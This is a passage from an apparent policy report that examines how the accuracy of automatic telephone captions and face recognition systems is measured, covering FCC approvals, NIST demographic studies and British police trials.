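| Clarity | by June 2020 | 6.3% to 35.9% |
| InnoCaption | December 2020 | 4.2% to 12.0% |
| ClearCaptions | April 2021 | 3.5% to 14.8% |

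MachineGenius, the first company that the FCC (2020) approved to caption calls without any CAs, did best. According to Next TV's *FCC (Conditionally) OKs First Automatic IP Captioning*, its average error rates were "significantly" lower than those of CAs. However, "comparable" overstates the results for the set as a whole. At the top of Clarity's error range, more than one word in three was wrong, nearly twice the highest average for CA-assisted services in the ClearCaptions test.

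There was no numerical accuracy standard for Clarity to fail. FCC rules required "competent" typing, grammar and spelling, and a verbatim record of the conversation. Captions also had to keep up with the speaker, but the only number relevant to delay was a minimum typing speed of 60 words a minute, well below the pace of ordinary talk. The lab's measurements were a great improvement on the 2018 ruling, which had offered no error rates, but the FCC could compare them only with the CA average and its own earlier approvals.

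### One wrong word or four

Because WER counts serious and trivial mistakes equally, it can rank the worse of two services higher. Suppose a receptionist at a clinic tells a patient, "You should not take the blue tablets tonight because the doctor wants to see the results of your blood test." The sentence has 20 words. One captioning service makes a single error, turning "not" into "now", so its WER is 1/20, or 5%. A second service produces "You should not take the blue tablet tonight because doctor wants to see the result of your blood tests." It substitutes three words and drops one, so its WER is 4/20, or 20%. By this measure the first service is four times as good, even though its error reverses the instruction and leads the patient to take the tablets.

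In its 2024 report on caption quality, the working group that MITRE convened acknowledged this weakness but thought that averaging over a large test set would partly make up for it. That would be true if a similar share of each service's errors were serious. But suppose service X gets five words in a hundred wrong and a fifth of its errors are serious, while service Y gets eight wrong and a twentieth are serious. X has the lower WER but makes one serious error per hundred words, compared with 0.4 for Y. A larger test set would not change that. The group also noted that CAs and software make different types of errors, so WER may be least reliable for the comparison the FCC wanted to make.

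One remedy is to give serious errors more weight. NER, a measure from live subtitling, deducts a quarter of a point for a minor error, half a point for a standard error and one point for a serious error. The first service loses one point for its serious error, and the second loses one point for its four minor errors. If the scorer divides by the 20 words spoken, both score 95%, so NER no longer ranks the worse service higher, but it does not rank the better one higher either.

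The working group looked more closely at a scheme called VIME, after its four classes of error: visible, invisible, minor and essential. A visible error is confusing enough for the reader to notice. An invisible error changes the meaning but leaves a sentence that reads well and suits the conversation, as "you should now take" does. A minor error affects an isolated word without changing the meaning. An essential error puts a wrong name, date, price or telephone number where the reader expects one, so it also passes unnoticed. The distinction between visible and invisible errors matters a good deal on the telephone, because a reader who notices a mistake can ask the caller to repeat the sentence.

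VIME does not set the weights, though. If a minor error has a weight of one, the service that told the patient to take the tablets scores worse only if an invisible error has a weight above four. Nobody has established the right weight, and it probably differs between a chat with a grandchild and a call about medicine.

Automatic-Caption Evaluation (ACE), from the Rochester Institute of Technology, does not require people to classify each error. A language model estimates how predictable the word was from its context and how much the captioned word differs in meaning from the spoken one. In a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, ACE predicted their ratings of how useful captions were better than WER did. But early research also found that ACE and WER were closely correlated, and if they nearly always rank services in the same order, ACE adds complexity for little benefit.

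The working group wanted evidence that any replacement for WER matched people's judgements more closely across a whole set of test material, not just word by word. The new measure also had to give identical captions identical scores, be unaffected by the topic or the type of captioning system, and be affordable for hundreds of samples. Two optional criteria were that scores remain comparable over the years and that ordinary people can understand them. VIME has trouble with cost, and also with consistency, because two judges may disagree about whether an error is minor. Measures that rely on AI may be cheap and repeatable, but it is often impossible to find out why a caption got its score. WER is still used partly because it is the measure that everybody can check.

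Even WER depends on many small decisions. The working group's rules run to several pages and cover "um", contractions, and whether "Kathy" may be spelt "Cathy". A telephone number counts as one word, so a single wrong digit counts as one error, the same as a missing "the". Corrections are harder to score, because CAs and some software fix words after displaying them. The group let testers score the accuracy of the first version, the final one or both, but chose to measure delay by when the first version appears. A tester who scores the final version for accuracy therefore credits a service with both the speed of its wrong guess and the accuracy of its later correction.

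Consumer groups told the FCC during the ClearCaptions case that WER alone was not enough. The FCC replied that ClearCaptions had also supplied results from another method. ClearCaptions had hired Cositics, a consulting firm that regularly tests captioning companies, to count "vital details", meaning words whose loss or replacement changes the meaning of a sentence. The automatic captions averaged 0.32 vital details missing and 2.69 changed, compared with industry averages of 1.69 and 3.56 for CA-assisted services.

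This is the best evidence that the software's advantage did not come from counting trivial errors. However, the applicant paid for the test, and the margin was small, with overall accuracy of 98.3% against 97.5%. Cositics measured delays of about four seconds against just over five, a much narrower gap than the lab found. It took the industry's delay figure from its own index, not from calls placed alongside ClearCaptions' own, so the two figures may reflect different material.

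The Cositics scores also show why the working group wanted measures that ordinary people can interpret. The same software was 98.3% accurate by Cositics' method and between 85.2% and 96.5% accurate by the lab's. ClearCaptions told customers that the FCC's lab had found its error rate up to five percent lower than human-assisted captioners', and that Cositics had found it about 1% more accurate. Both statements are roughly right in percentage points, but few customers could have known that the two numbers measured different things.

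### Approval on condition

The FCC's approvals were provisional. ClearCaptions could draw on the fund for up to two years while the FCC verified that its automatic service met the minimum standards in actual operation. ClearCaptions had to report complaints every quarter, identify which calls and minutes had no CA, and report separately how quickly each kind of service answered. The FCC could ask for further test results and make unannounced visits. If the FCC found that the company could not support its claims, it could refuse full approval, and the provisional approval would lapse 35 days later.

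None of the compulsory reports measured accuracy. Complaints are the closest substitute, but users complain only about mistakes they notice. A service that made mostly errors users didn't notice might therefore receive fewer complaints than one whose errors were mostly obvious but fairly harmless.

Neither the FCC nor the companies appear to have published the complaint reports or a summary of them. ClearCaptions did cite one figure from after the approval in a later dispute. TDI, NAD and HLAA's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024) quoted the company as reporting that 89% of the automatically captioned calls it checked in June 2021 were 95% accurate (presumably meaning at least 95%). That would leave about one call in nine below 95%. The quotation doesn't include how many calls the company evaluated, how it chose them or how it scored them. It is also unclear how ClearCaptions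 knew what the callers had said, since FCC rules forbid captioning companies to keep the content of calls. Without a matching figure for CAs, the 89% can't show whether users gained or lost.

After captioning real calls automatically for several years, ClearCaptions told the FCC in 2024 that the technology alone was "not ready for the complexity of all IP CTS calls". It recommended transferring calls with accents, noise or unusual speech to CAs. ClearCaptions had a commercial reason to stress this, since it employed CAs and some of its rivals did not. Still, its software had beaten the CA average in the lab, and the company did not believe that the average held for every call.

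By then the provisional period was long over. The FCC (2023) gave ClearCaptions full approval for five years on 4 April 2023, nine days before the two years ran out. The agency acted against MachineGenius in the meantime, but over paperwork. According to *FCC Settles with MachineGenius Over TRS Violations*, by the fund's administrator, Rolka Loube, the company agreed to pay $400,000 and to collect proper self-certifications, the statements that users must sign when they register. Conditional approval could have produced the operational evidence that both sides lacked, but the way the FCC ran it, the public learned almost nothing about errors.

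### Why the consumer groups stopped opposing approvals

The Clear2Connect Coalition denounced the first approval in May 2020. TDI's *FCC Filing Amendment to Application of ClearCaptions for Certification as a Provider* records that HLAA and others were still asking the FCC that autumn to reconsider certifying automatic services, including ClearCaptions'. But in March 2021, HLAA, TDI and their partners told the FCC that they would not specifically oppose pending applications for services of similar quality to those already approved. The FCC approved ClearCaptions the next month without opposition.

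The test results had not persuaded the groups, who still objected that the FCC was approving companies "without first creating technology-neutral minimum standards", meaning standards that would apply equally to software and CAs. They reasoned, however, that once several automatic services were on the market, refusing the next one would not help consumers. This was tactically sensible, but if the test is whether a service is "similar to those already approved", earlier approvals become the standard, and one of them had a WER range reaching 35.9%. An applicant could do much worse than the average CA-assisted service and still resemble a company with FCC approval.

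The groups also asked the FCC to require ClearCaptions to let users choose between software and a CA. InnoCaption already offered this choice, as the FCC (2020) noted when it approved that company, but the other two approved services did not. The bureau handling the application declined, saying that only the full Commission could impose such a rule. It gave much the same answer to RAZ Mobility, which thought the fund should not pay for automatic captions at all when Google's Pixel phones could caption calls for free. People who objected to the policy therefore could not change it by contesting individual approvals.

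### Eleven organisations try to agree on a test

In February 2023 MITRE brought together consumer advocates, captioning companies and researchers to work out how to measure caption quality. The group had eleven voting members: five captioning companies, three consumer or disability organisations, two academic institutions and an international association of captioners. It met every two weeks and reported in June 2024 with six recommendations.

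| Recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Start formalising caption standards through an accredited standards body | Unanimous |
| Keep refining the measures, since no single one suits every user | Unanimous |
| Adopt a common, public test method | Unanimous |
| Measure WER and delay, and survey non-speech information, punctuation and formatting | Strong |
| Share research plans and results | Agreed in principle, no consensus on how |
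| Carry out research to set thresholds that apply equally to software and CAs | Unanimous |

Companies that use CAs, companies selling automatic captions and the users' own organisations therefore agreed on how to run a test. Their method would replace scripts with natural conversations, recorded by people who had agreed to play roles where necessary. The mix of calls would match real use, except that emergency calls would get extra weight. Speakers would include old people, children under eight and people with deaf accents. The group wanted the recordings kept secret while they were in use, and it ruled out any material that a company had used to tune its system. Results would come with confidence intervals, and regulators would not base decisions on differences that were not statistically significant.

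The group could not ensure that its test matched the real mix of calls, because privacy rules severely limit how far anyone may analyse relay calls. It suggested separate studies to check whether the test predicted performance on accents or topics that it left out.

The group also agreed that perhaps no service yet provided functional equivalence, and advised the FCC to distinguish between what is feasible now and what the law requires. Showing that software is as accurate as a CA therefore does not show that it meets the legal standard, because the CA may not meet it either. For the same reason, requiring every company to match the average CA, as many advocates had asked, might not be enough to meet the standard.

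WER was more divisive than the vote suggests. Ten of the eleven organisations, all but ClearCaptions, were listed as supporting its use for the time being. Yet seven of the eleven, including most of these supporters, approved a statement by the captioners' association opposing WER as the sole measure of accuracy. Organisations that took both positions would accept WER as a stopgap but feared it might become permanent.

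The split over publishing research was also unexpected. Four companies supported the stricter of the two proposals, which included advance public comment and a six-month deadline. The consumer organisations, the academics, the captioners' association and ClearCaptions preferred the looser one. Companies had a clear interest in seeing studies that might affect their income while they could still object, and researchers had an interest in keeping their results eligible for journals. The group first saw the looser proposal at its last meeting, so the split may have been due as much to haste as to principle.

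The group called its failure to survey a large sample of users "a significant weakness". It recommended running a randomised survey once a central database of IP CTS users was ready, but as of January 2026 the FCC had not announced that the database could accept users' details.

### Separate payments and a right to a human

The FCC changed what it pays for captions before it settled the standards for them. The Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes New Rules for Captioned Phone Calls* describes the FCC's plan to pay less for automatic captions because they cost less to produce. In July 2024 the FCC adopted separate rates for five years. According to its *Order* (2026), the rate for automatic captions began at $1.17 a minute and has fallen to $0.95 for the year from July 2026. The rate for captions involving a communications assistant (CA) has risen with inflation from $1.35 to $1.45, plus $0.23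 if the CA earns at least $18.38 an hour.

The basic gap has therefore widened from 18 cents a minute to 50. Under the old single rate, a company that moved a difficult call from a CA to software kept the whole saving. It now loses at least 50 cents of revenue for every minute it moves, which weakens the temptation but may not remove it, depending on what CAs cost. The FCC justified paying more for CAs on the grounds that their continued availability "may be essential" to functional equivalence for a substantial portion of calls. That seems inconsistent with its approval of companies that have no CAs, unless one assumes that users will always find the right company.

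The May 2024 petition challenged that assumption by asking for a right to switch to a CA during a call. According to Rolka Loube's *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option*, the petitioners (TDI, the National Association of the Deaf, or NAD, and HLAA) also asked the FCC to certify no more automatic-only companies until it had made such a rule, and to finish its work on common performance standards.

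Some companies objected that users, especially older ones, might find a choice between automatic and human captions confusing, or might switch when the software was doing better. ClearCaptions preferred to let its own software decide. Nagish, which sells automatic captions, complained that every company would have to set up call centres. TDI, NAD and HLAA answered that people reading a caption they can't follow are the best judges of whether it is working. They added that some users cannot choose their company, such as those in prisons and emergency shelters, where the institution registers the device. Nagish's point about cost became weaker after CaptionCall said it was willing to explore selling CA captions wholesale to its competitors. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and the makers of CapTel all supported letting users switch, but they already had CAs, and the rule would have burdened mainly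 their rivals.

A switch would also generate evidence, because each request for a CA would give the company a record that the software had apparently failed on that call, without the company needing to keep any of the conversation. TDI, NAD and HLAA expected such records to show companies where their software was weak and help the FCC set standards. The records would be biased, because people don't switch over errors they can't see, and some may prefer a CA out of habit. But they would cover millions of real calls, which neither the lab tests nor the complaint reports could.

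The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (January 2026) mentions the petition only in a footnote and does not grant it. The notice concerns a related service, IP Relay, whose users type their side of the call and read the other party's. Two companies already ran it without CAs. The FCC asked whether it should require a human option in every IP Relay service, and whether accuracy standards should be stricter than for captioned calls, since most IP Relay users cannot fall back on hearing. It also asked whether an independent body should do the testing, whether to publish the results on a dashboard, and whether to withhold payment from companies that fell short.

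Consumer groups had been raising similar questions about captioned calls since 2018. In the same notice, the FCC cited the National Test Lab in writing that automatic captions often approach or surpass human accuracy, and said it was still developing numerical standards for IP CTS. Approvals have meanwhile continued. NexTalk (2025), an automatic service with conditional approval since 2024, announced in December 2025 that the FCC had approved it. It advertised its word error rate as among the best in the industry. The FCC's *Report and Order* (2026), adopted in August, amended the relay rules again, but only to remove an obsolete format for text telephones.

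## Face recognition algorithms tested on stored photographs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has tested face recognition software for more than 20 years. It runs the software on stored photographs, which makes these tests technology evaluations. Two of the objections to the caption studies are weak here, because NIST uses millions of photographs and gives every developer's software the same ones. The objection that results may not hold in everyday use is harder to answer.

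Developers can enter for free. They sign an agreement, fit their software to NIST's programming interface and send it in encrypted form, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, which describes one of the tests. The software is a compiled "black box", according to NIST (2020), so NIST can run it without seeing how it works. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries and warns developers that NIST will publish their results under their names.

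The photographs come from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. NIST never shows them to developers, who therefore cannot tune their software to them directly. The FCC's test was less well protected, because ClearCaptions had tried its software on four of the five test scripts beforehand. NIST's protection is still incomplete, because a developer can enter a new algorithm every four months and learn from the scores which changes help on NIST's photographs.

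### Matches, misses and the threshold

Face recognition software does two main jobs. In one-to-one verification, it compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, for example when a traveller presents a passport. In one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with every face in a database to identify the person. For both jobs, the software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists to produce a similarity score. It reports a possible match when the score reaches the match threshold, which the system's owner chooses.

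In verification, the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that fall below it. In searches, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return them. NIST usually publishes the miss rate, which is 100% minus the TPIR.

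Suppose a casino searches every visitor's face against a list of banned gamblers. Over a few months 100 banned gamblers and 100,000 other people come in. With made-up but plausible error rates, the same software could produce any of these results:

| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Banned gamblers found | Other visitors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 2% | 98 | 2,000 |
| 70 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 500 |
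| 80 | 88% | 0.05% | 88 | 50 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 lets ten more banned gamblers in but spares 1,950 other visitors a false alert. It also raises the share of alerts that are correct from fewer than one in 20 to nearly two in three. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 98% detection rate or a 0.05% false alarm rate, but the casino can't have both at once. An accuracy figure for a search therefore means little without the other error rate at the same threshold.

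Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a person looks through them. The FPIR is then 100%, because a search for somebody who isn't in the database still returns 50 wrong people. NIST publishes separate rankings for this use and for automated use with a high threshold, and the two can differ a good deal. NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first, but with a score too weak to tell from a false match. An investigator would have seen that person at the top of the list, whereas a system with a high threshold would have reported nothing.

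### The demographic study of 2019

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how these errors vary with race, sex and age. The researchers tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. The first three kinds mostly met official portrait standards, but the border pictures did not because staff had to take them quickly and in poorer surroundings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the rest the researchers used country of birth and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

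False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration portraits, they were highest among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, though the study did not investigate causes. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and old people.

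Differences in false negatives were much smaller, usually below a factor of three, and which groups had more of them depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, the software missed Black people least often and Asian people and American Indians more often. In the border pictures, it missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. Grother and colleagues attributed this difference to image quality, since police mugshot equipment follows a standard meant to produce good pictures of people of every race. Someone who tested only on mugshots could have wrongly concluded that the software also missed Black people least often at the border.

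The study is valuable partly because Grother and colleagues applied one threshold to everybody, as nearly all real systems do, and reported both false matches and misses. Most academic researchers had set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups had the same false match rate, and then compared the misses. If a single threshold gives one false match in 100,000 for one group and one in 1,000 for another, a researcher who raises it for the second group until the rates are equal will not report the hundredfold difference.

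The evidence on searches was narrower because NIST used only one FBI database, of 1.6 million mugshots. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen false positive identification rate for white men, such as 0.3%, then measured the rate for other groups at the same threshold. Black women had higher rates with many of the algorithms, but algorithms from six developers, including Idemia and NEC, showed no detectable difference between groups.

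### Why both sides cite the same study

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, used the study to defend the technology. Its paper *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasised that differences between demographic groups were "undetectable" in the best search algorithms, and that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Civil liberties critics cite the factors of 10 to 100 and ask who is harmed by the extra errors.

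The association's own example shows that both can be right. One algorithm had a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. In 10,000 comparisons between different people within each group, the software would wrongly match about one pair of white men, two or three pairs of Black men and ten pairs of Black women. It would be right in at least 99.9% of these comparisons for every group, but would still wrongly match Black women ten times as often as white men.

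Whether 0.1% is small depends on how many comparisons the system makes. A passport gate makes one for each traveller, but a search compares one face with the whole database. NIST (2022) gives a formula that connects the two:

FPIRᵢ = Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

Here FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people in group i falsely match people in group j, and nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the database. The formula holds when each false match rate is far below 1/nⱼ and the software searches by making a series of separate comparisons, which not all algorithms do.

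Suppose an operator raises the threshold until white men have one false match in a million comparisons, and the tenfold gap remains, so that Black women have one in 100,000. If the database holds 1,000 white men and 1,000 Black women, and false matches across groups are rare enough to ignore, the FPIR is 0.1% for white men and 1% for Black women. In 10,000 searches for each group, the system will wrongly flag 10 white men and 100 Black women, though the operator could truthfully claim at least 99% accuracy for both groups.

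The association pointed out that many databases are small, such as the 250 passengers booked on a flight, and that this limits false positives. Under the formula, false positives increase with the size of the database. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million people would return about 12 false matches on average.

The association had a good technical objection to some of the largest ratios. One of the most accurate verification algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia but only 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, whose ethnic majority is closely related to Somalis. Mislabelled photographs or differences in how officials took them might explain such a large gap. But this objection affects one outlier, and the study found large differences across whole regions. The association's argument based on the best algorithms is also limited,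 because the finding of no detectable difference covered six developers and one mugshot database.

Like captions, face recognition had no agreed pass mark. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics.

### Results and changes since 2019

Face recognition has improved greatly, but the products on the market vary. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) charts error rates at a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons. The oldest algorithm on the chart rejected 28% of genuine pairs, and the newest fewer than 0.2%. By March 2026 developers had entered more than 350 algorithms in the verification test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that one ranked 112th on border photographs rejected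 1.08% of genuine pairs at the same threshold. A buyer therefore learns very little from a company's claim that NIST has tested its software.

For searches, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave NEC's miss rate as 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most search categories, including one with a database of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gave no error rates, so a 40% cut could mean a fall from 5% to 3% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

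At these levels the test begins to limit what NIST can measure. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, attributed some high-scoring false matches to twins and siblings, and others to records that list one person under two identities. In the second case the software may have made a correct match that was counted as an error because of a wrong label. The vendor ROC complained at a 2025 NIST conference that the tests were becoming saturated and nobody could tell what errors remained. It asked whether NIST should remove unusable photographs or give credit to software that flags them. Small differences at the top of the rankings may therefore reflect how each algorithm treats a few bad records.

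Some algorithms still have much higher false match rates for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now compares 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and both sexes) and publishes the ratio of each algorithm's highest false match rate to its lowest. In June 2026, Grother showed results for one verification algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, it falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a fifteenfold difference.

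In his starker example, for searches, the threshold was set for an overall FPIR of 0.2%, or one search in 500. One algorithm wrongly returned somebody in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. An operator who relied on the overall rate would expect 20 false positives from 10,000 searches, but would get about 625 if all the searches were for East Asian women and the database resembled NIST's. There would be fewer false positives if the database contained few East Asian women, because the wrong person returned is usually of the same sex and from the same region as the person searched for.

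NIST split the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and a separate evaluation for tasks such as estimating age. It stopped testing from early August to 8 September 2025 to update its systems, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*. Testing stopped again during the government shutdown that October. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*, this deprived companies of new results around which they time product launches and sales. New verification results appeared in January and March 2026.

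### What stored photographs leave out

Critics had complained that NIST's standard-quality images "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues replied in the 2019 study that they had found differences between groups even in high-quality photographs, especially in false positives, and that they had also included lower-quality border pictures. They added that good portraits are normal in some uses, because the FBI and others had worked since the 1990s to make police take standard mugshots.

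This answer is stronger for false positives than for misses. False positives arise mainly because two people look alike to the software, so a better camera won't remove them. For misses, NEC's *NIST Validation* reports that one of its algorithms missed 0.17% of people when searching with mugshots in 2022 and 1.2% when searching with webcam pictures, both at an FPIR of 0.1%. The type of camera alone was associated with seven times as many misses. The 2019 study used no video surveillance or internet pictures, so a shopkeeper can't use it to predict how software will perform on a ceiling camera. NIST has since run a separate test on video of people who are not posing.

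Poor pictures can also produce more false matches. In the 2026 talk, Grother showed that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels had scored highly against the wrong person, and that false matches and misses both increased as a head turned away from the camera. A threshold that works on passport portraits may therefore produce more of both errors in a shop.

Searches are also less reliable when the stored photograph is old. Grother said that a search with a recent leading algorithm would succeed every time if the person was in the database, the stored photograph was not too old, and the image was unmanipulated and of adequate quality. In a search of 1.6 million border photographs, Clearview AI's algorithm of February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

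NIST also does not test finished commercial products. It describes the entries as prototypes from research laboratories, and a company may sell an older version or one altered to run faster. New tests may not cover software already in service, because NIST normally runs only a developer's two most recent algorithms on new photographs. Grother and colleagues replied that owners must know their own algorithm, and would usually learn more by measuring it on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. This is sound advice, but it leaves the most relevant test to the organisation that has already decided to buy, and the people whose faces it scans may never see the results.

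The industry mainly replies that a trained person checks the software's suggestions before anything serious happens. For investigations without a threshold, NIST agrees that differences in the algorithm's false positives are "immaterial", because every search returns the same number of faces. But the risk of error then passes to the reviewer. Grother and colleagues did not test reviewers, though they cited evidence that people often do this task poorly.

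Soon after the 2019 study, the Security Industry Association wrote that US police had used face recognition for over a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. That claim is now out of date, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police detained one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nine cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches led to arrests and some mistakes never become known. They do show that human review can fail even when the evidence to correct the software is readily available.

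The Federation of American Scientists also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the company from using it in stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. NIST's results would lead one to expect a difference in this direction. But the regulators observed a whole system, so poor photographs or careless staff could have contributed to the difference along with the algorithm.

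### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

The Department of Homeland Security tests some of what NIST leaves out through scenario evaluations, in which volunteers walk up to real cameras at a facility in Maryland. In the autumn of 2020, the department tested six camera systems and 13 matching algorithms, in 60 combinations, on 582 volunteers. The median combination identified about 93% of people without masks, and the best identified close to 100%. When the volunteers wore masks, the figures fell to about 77% and 96%. The department counted a failure if the camera never took a usable picture of a volunteer, which cannot happen in a test that starts from stored photographs. The gap between the median and the best therefore reflects the choice of camera as well as algorithm.

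A test of 582 people can't measure rare false matches, because it has only 169,071 possible pairs. Even if the pairs were independent and none matched falsely, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the false match rate at about one in 56,000. NIST can form about 500 billion pairs from a million photographs of different people. These pairs aren't independent either, because each photograph appears in many of them, but there are enough to study error rates of one in a million separately for 50 groups.

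A study for Homeland Security, cited by Grother and colleagues, also showed that a false match rate depends on which people the tester compares. Using a leading commercial algorithm, it found that pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing them at random. Random pairs are easier to tell apart because many pair a young man with an old woman. An advertised rate of one in a million on random pairs could therefore mean about one in 10,000 for an impostor of the victim's age, sex and race. NIST now compares groups using the harder pairs, matching people by sex, age band and region of birth.

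## Face recognition for British police: test sets and street deployments

British police use face recognition in two main ways. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database of custody photographs. In a live deployment, cameras scan people in the street and alert officers to any face that resembles one on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Testers have measured both with recruited volunteers, and police forces also publish how many false alerts their live cameras produce. Those published figures can be used to check whether test results hold in actual use, which is not possible with NIST's stored photographs.

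### One alert in five or one face in a thousand

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray, two researchers from the University of Essex, watched the last six from beginning to end and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They analysed 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had matched eight to the watchlist correctly and 14 incorrectly.

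Eight out of 42 is 19%, so trade press coverage such as *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) described the system as 81% inaccurate. The police answered that it was wrong about only 0.1% of the faces it processed. As Verdict explained, the two sides were dividing by different totals, and the trials yield other percentages too.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
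|---|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed as correct | 8 of 42 alerts | 19% |
| Stops that found the right person | 8 of 22 stops | 36% |
| Alerts that officers dismissed | 16 of 42 alerts | 38% |
| Faces that set off a false alert | false alerts ÷ all faces scanned | about 0.1% |

The last figure comes from the force's own evaluation. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) quotes it as an average over four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people, along with a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of about 72%.

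The Essex and police figures can both be right if roughly one passer-by in 3,000 was on the watchlist. Suppose 300,000 people walk past the cameras and 100 of them are on the list. With a TPIR of 72%, the system finds 72 of the 100. With a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%, it also flags about 300 of the others, so 72 of about 372 alerts, or 19%, are correct.

The claim of 81% inaccuracy goes further than the evidence, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people matched. Fussey and Murray wrote only that eight matches were verifiably correct. If the 16 alerts that officers dismissed were all wrong, between eight and 12 of the 42 matches were correct, depending on how many of the four people who got away had been correctly matched.

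Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects that the police figure does not show how many alerts are correct. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false. The false alert rate was therefore 0.08% when measured against all faces, but 87.5% when measured against alerts. An officer who is about to stop someone needs to know the second figure. However, it is an imperfect measure of the software because it depends on who happens to walk past. If no wanted person had come to Oxford Circus that day, every alert would have been false, however good the software was.

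The trials also showed that human review was a poor filter, since at least 14 of the 26 people officers decided to stop were the wrong people. Fussey and Murray thought that officers tended to presume they should intervene. Even a correct match could lead to a questionable stop, because some watchlist entries were out of date and listed people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. More broadly, the two researchers criticised the force for planning how to measure accuracy but not how to find out whether the cameras were useful to the police.

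### Volunteers in a real crowd

The Home Office then paid for a larger test by the National Physical Laboratory. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras about ten times each during five live deployments in London and Cardiff, for some 4,000 walks in total. Most were hired extras, and some were police cadets. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through the NEC software that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces used, rather than having the police put the volunteers on the operational watchlist.

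The laboratory measured true positives by adding the volunteers' photographs to a test watchlist. It measured false positives by removing the photographs and counting the times the software matched a volunteer to somebody else. It ignored matches involving members of the public because it could not identify them.

False matches are rare, so to produce enough to count, the laboratory used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. No live deployment by the Metropolitan Police had used a watchlist of more than 10,000 photographs. The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white people.

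| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Asian volunteers wrongly matched | Black volunteers wrongly matched | White volunteers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At the lowest threshold, the software wrongly matched 20% of the Black volunteers at least once, compared with 8% of the Asian and 2% of the white volunteers.

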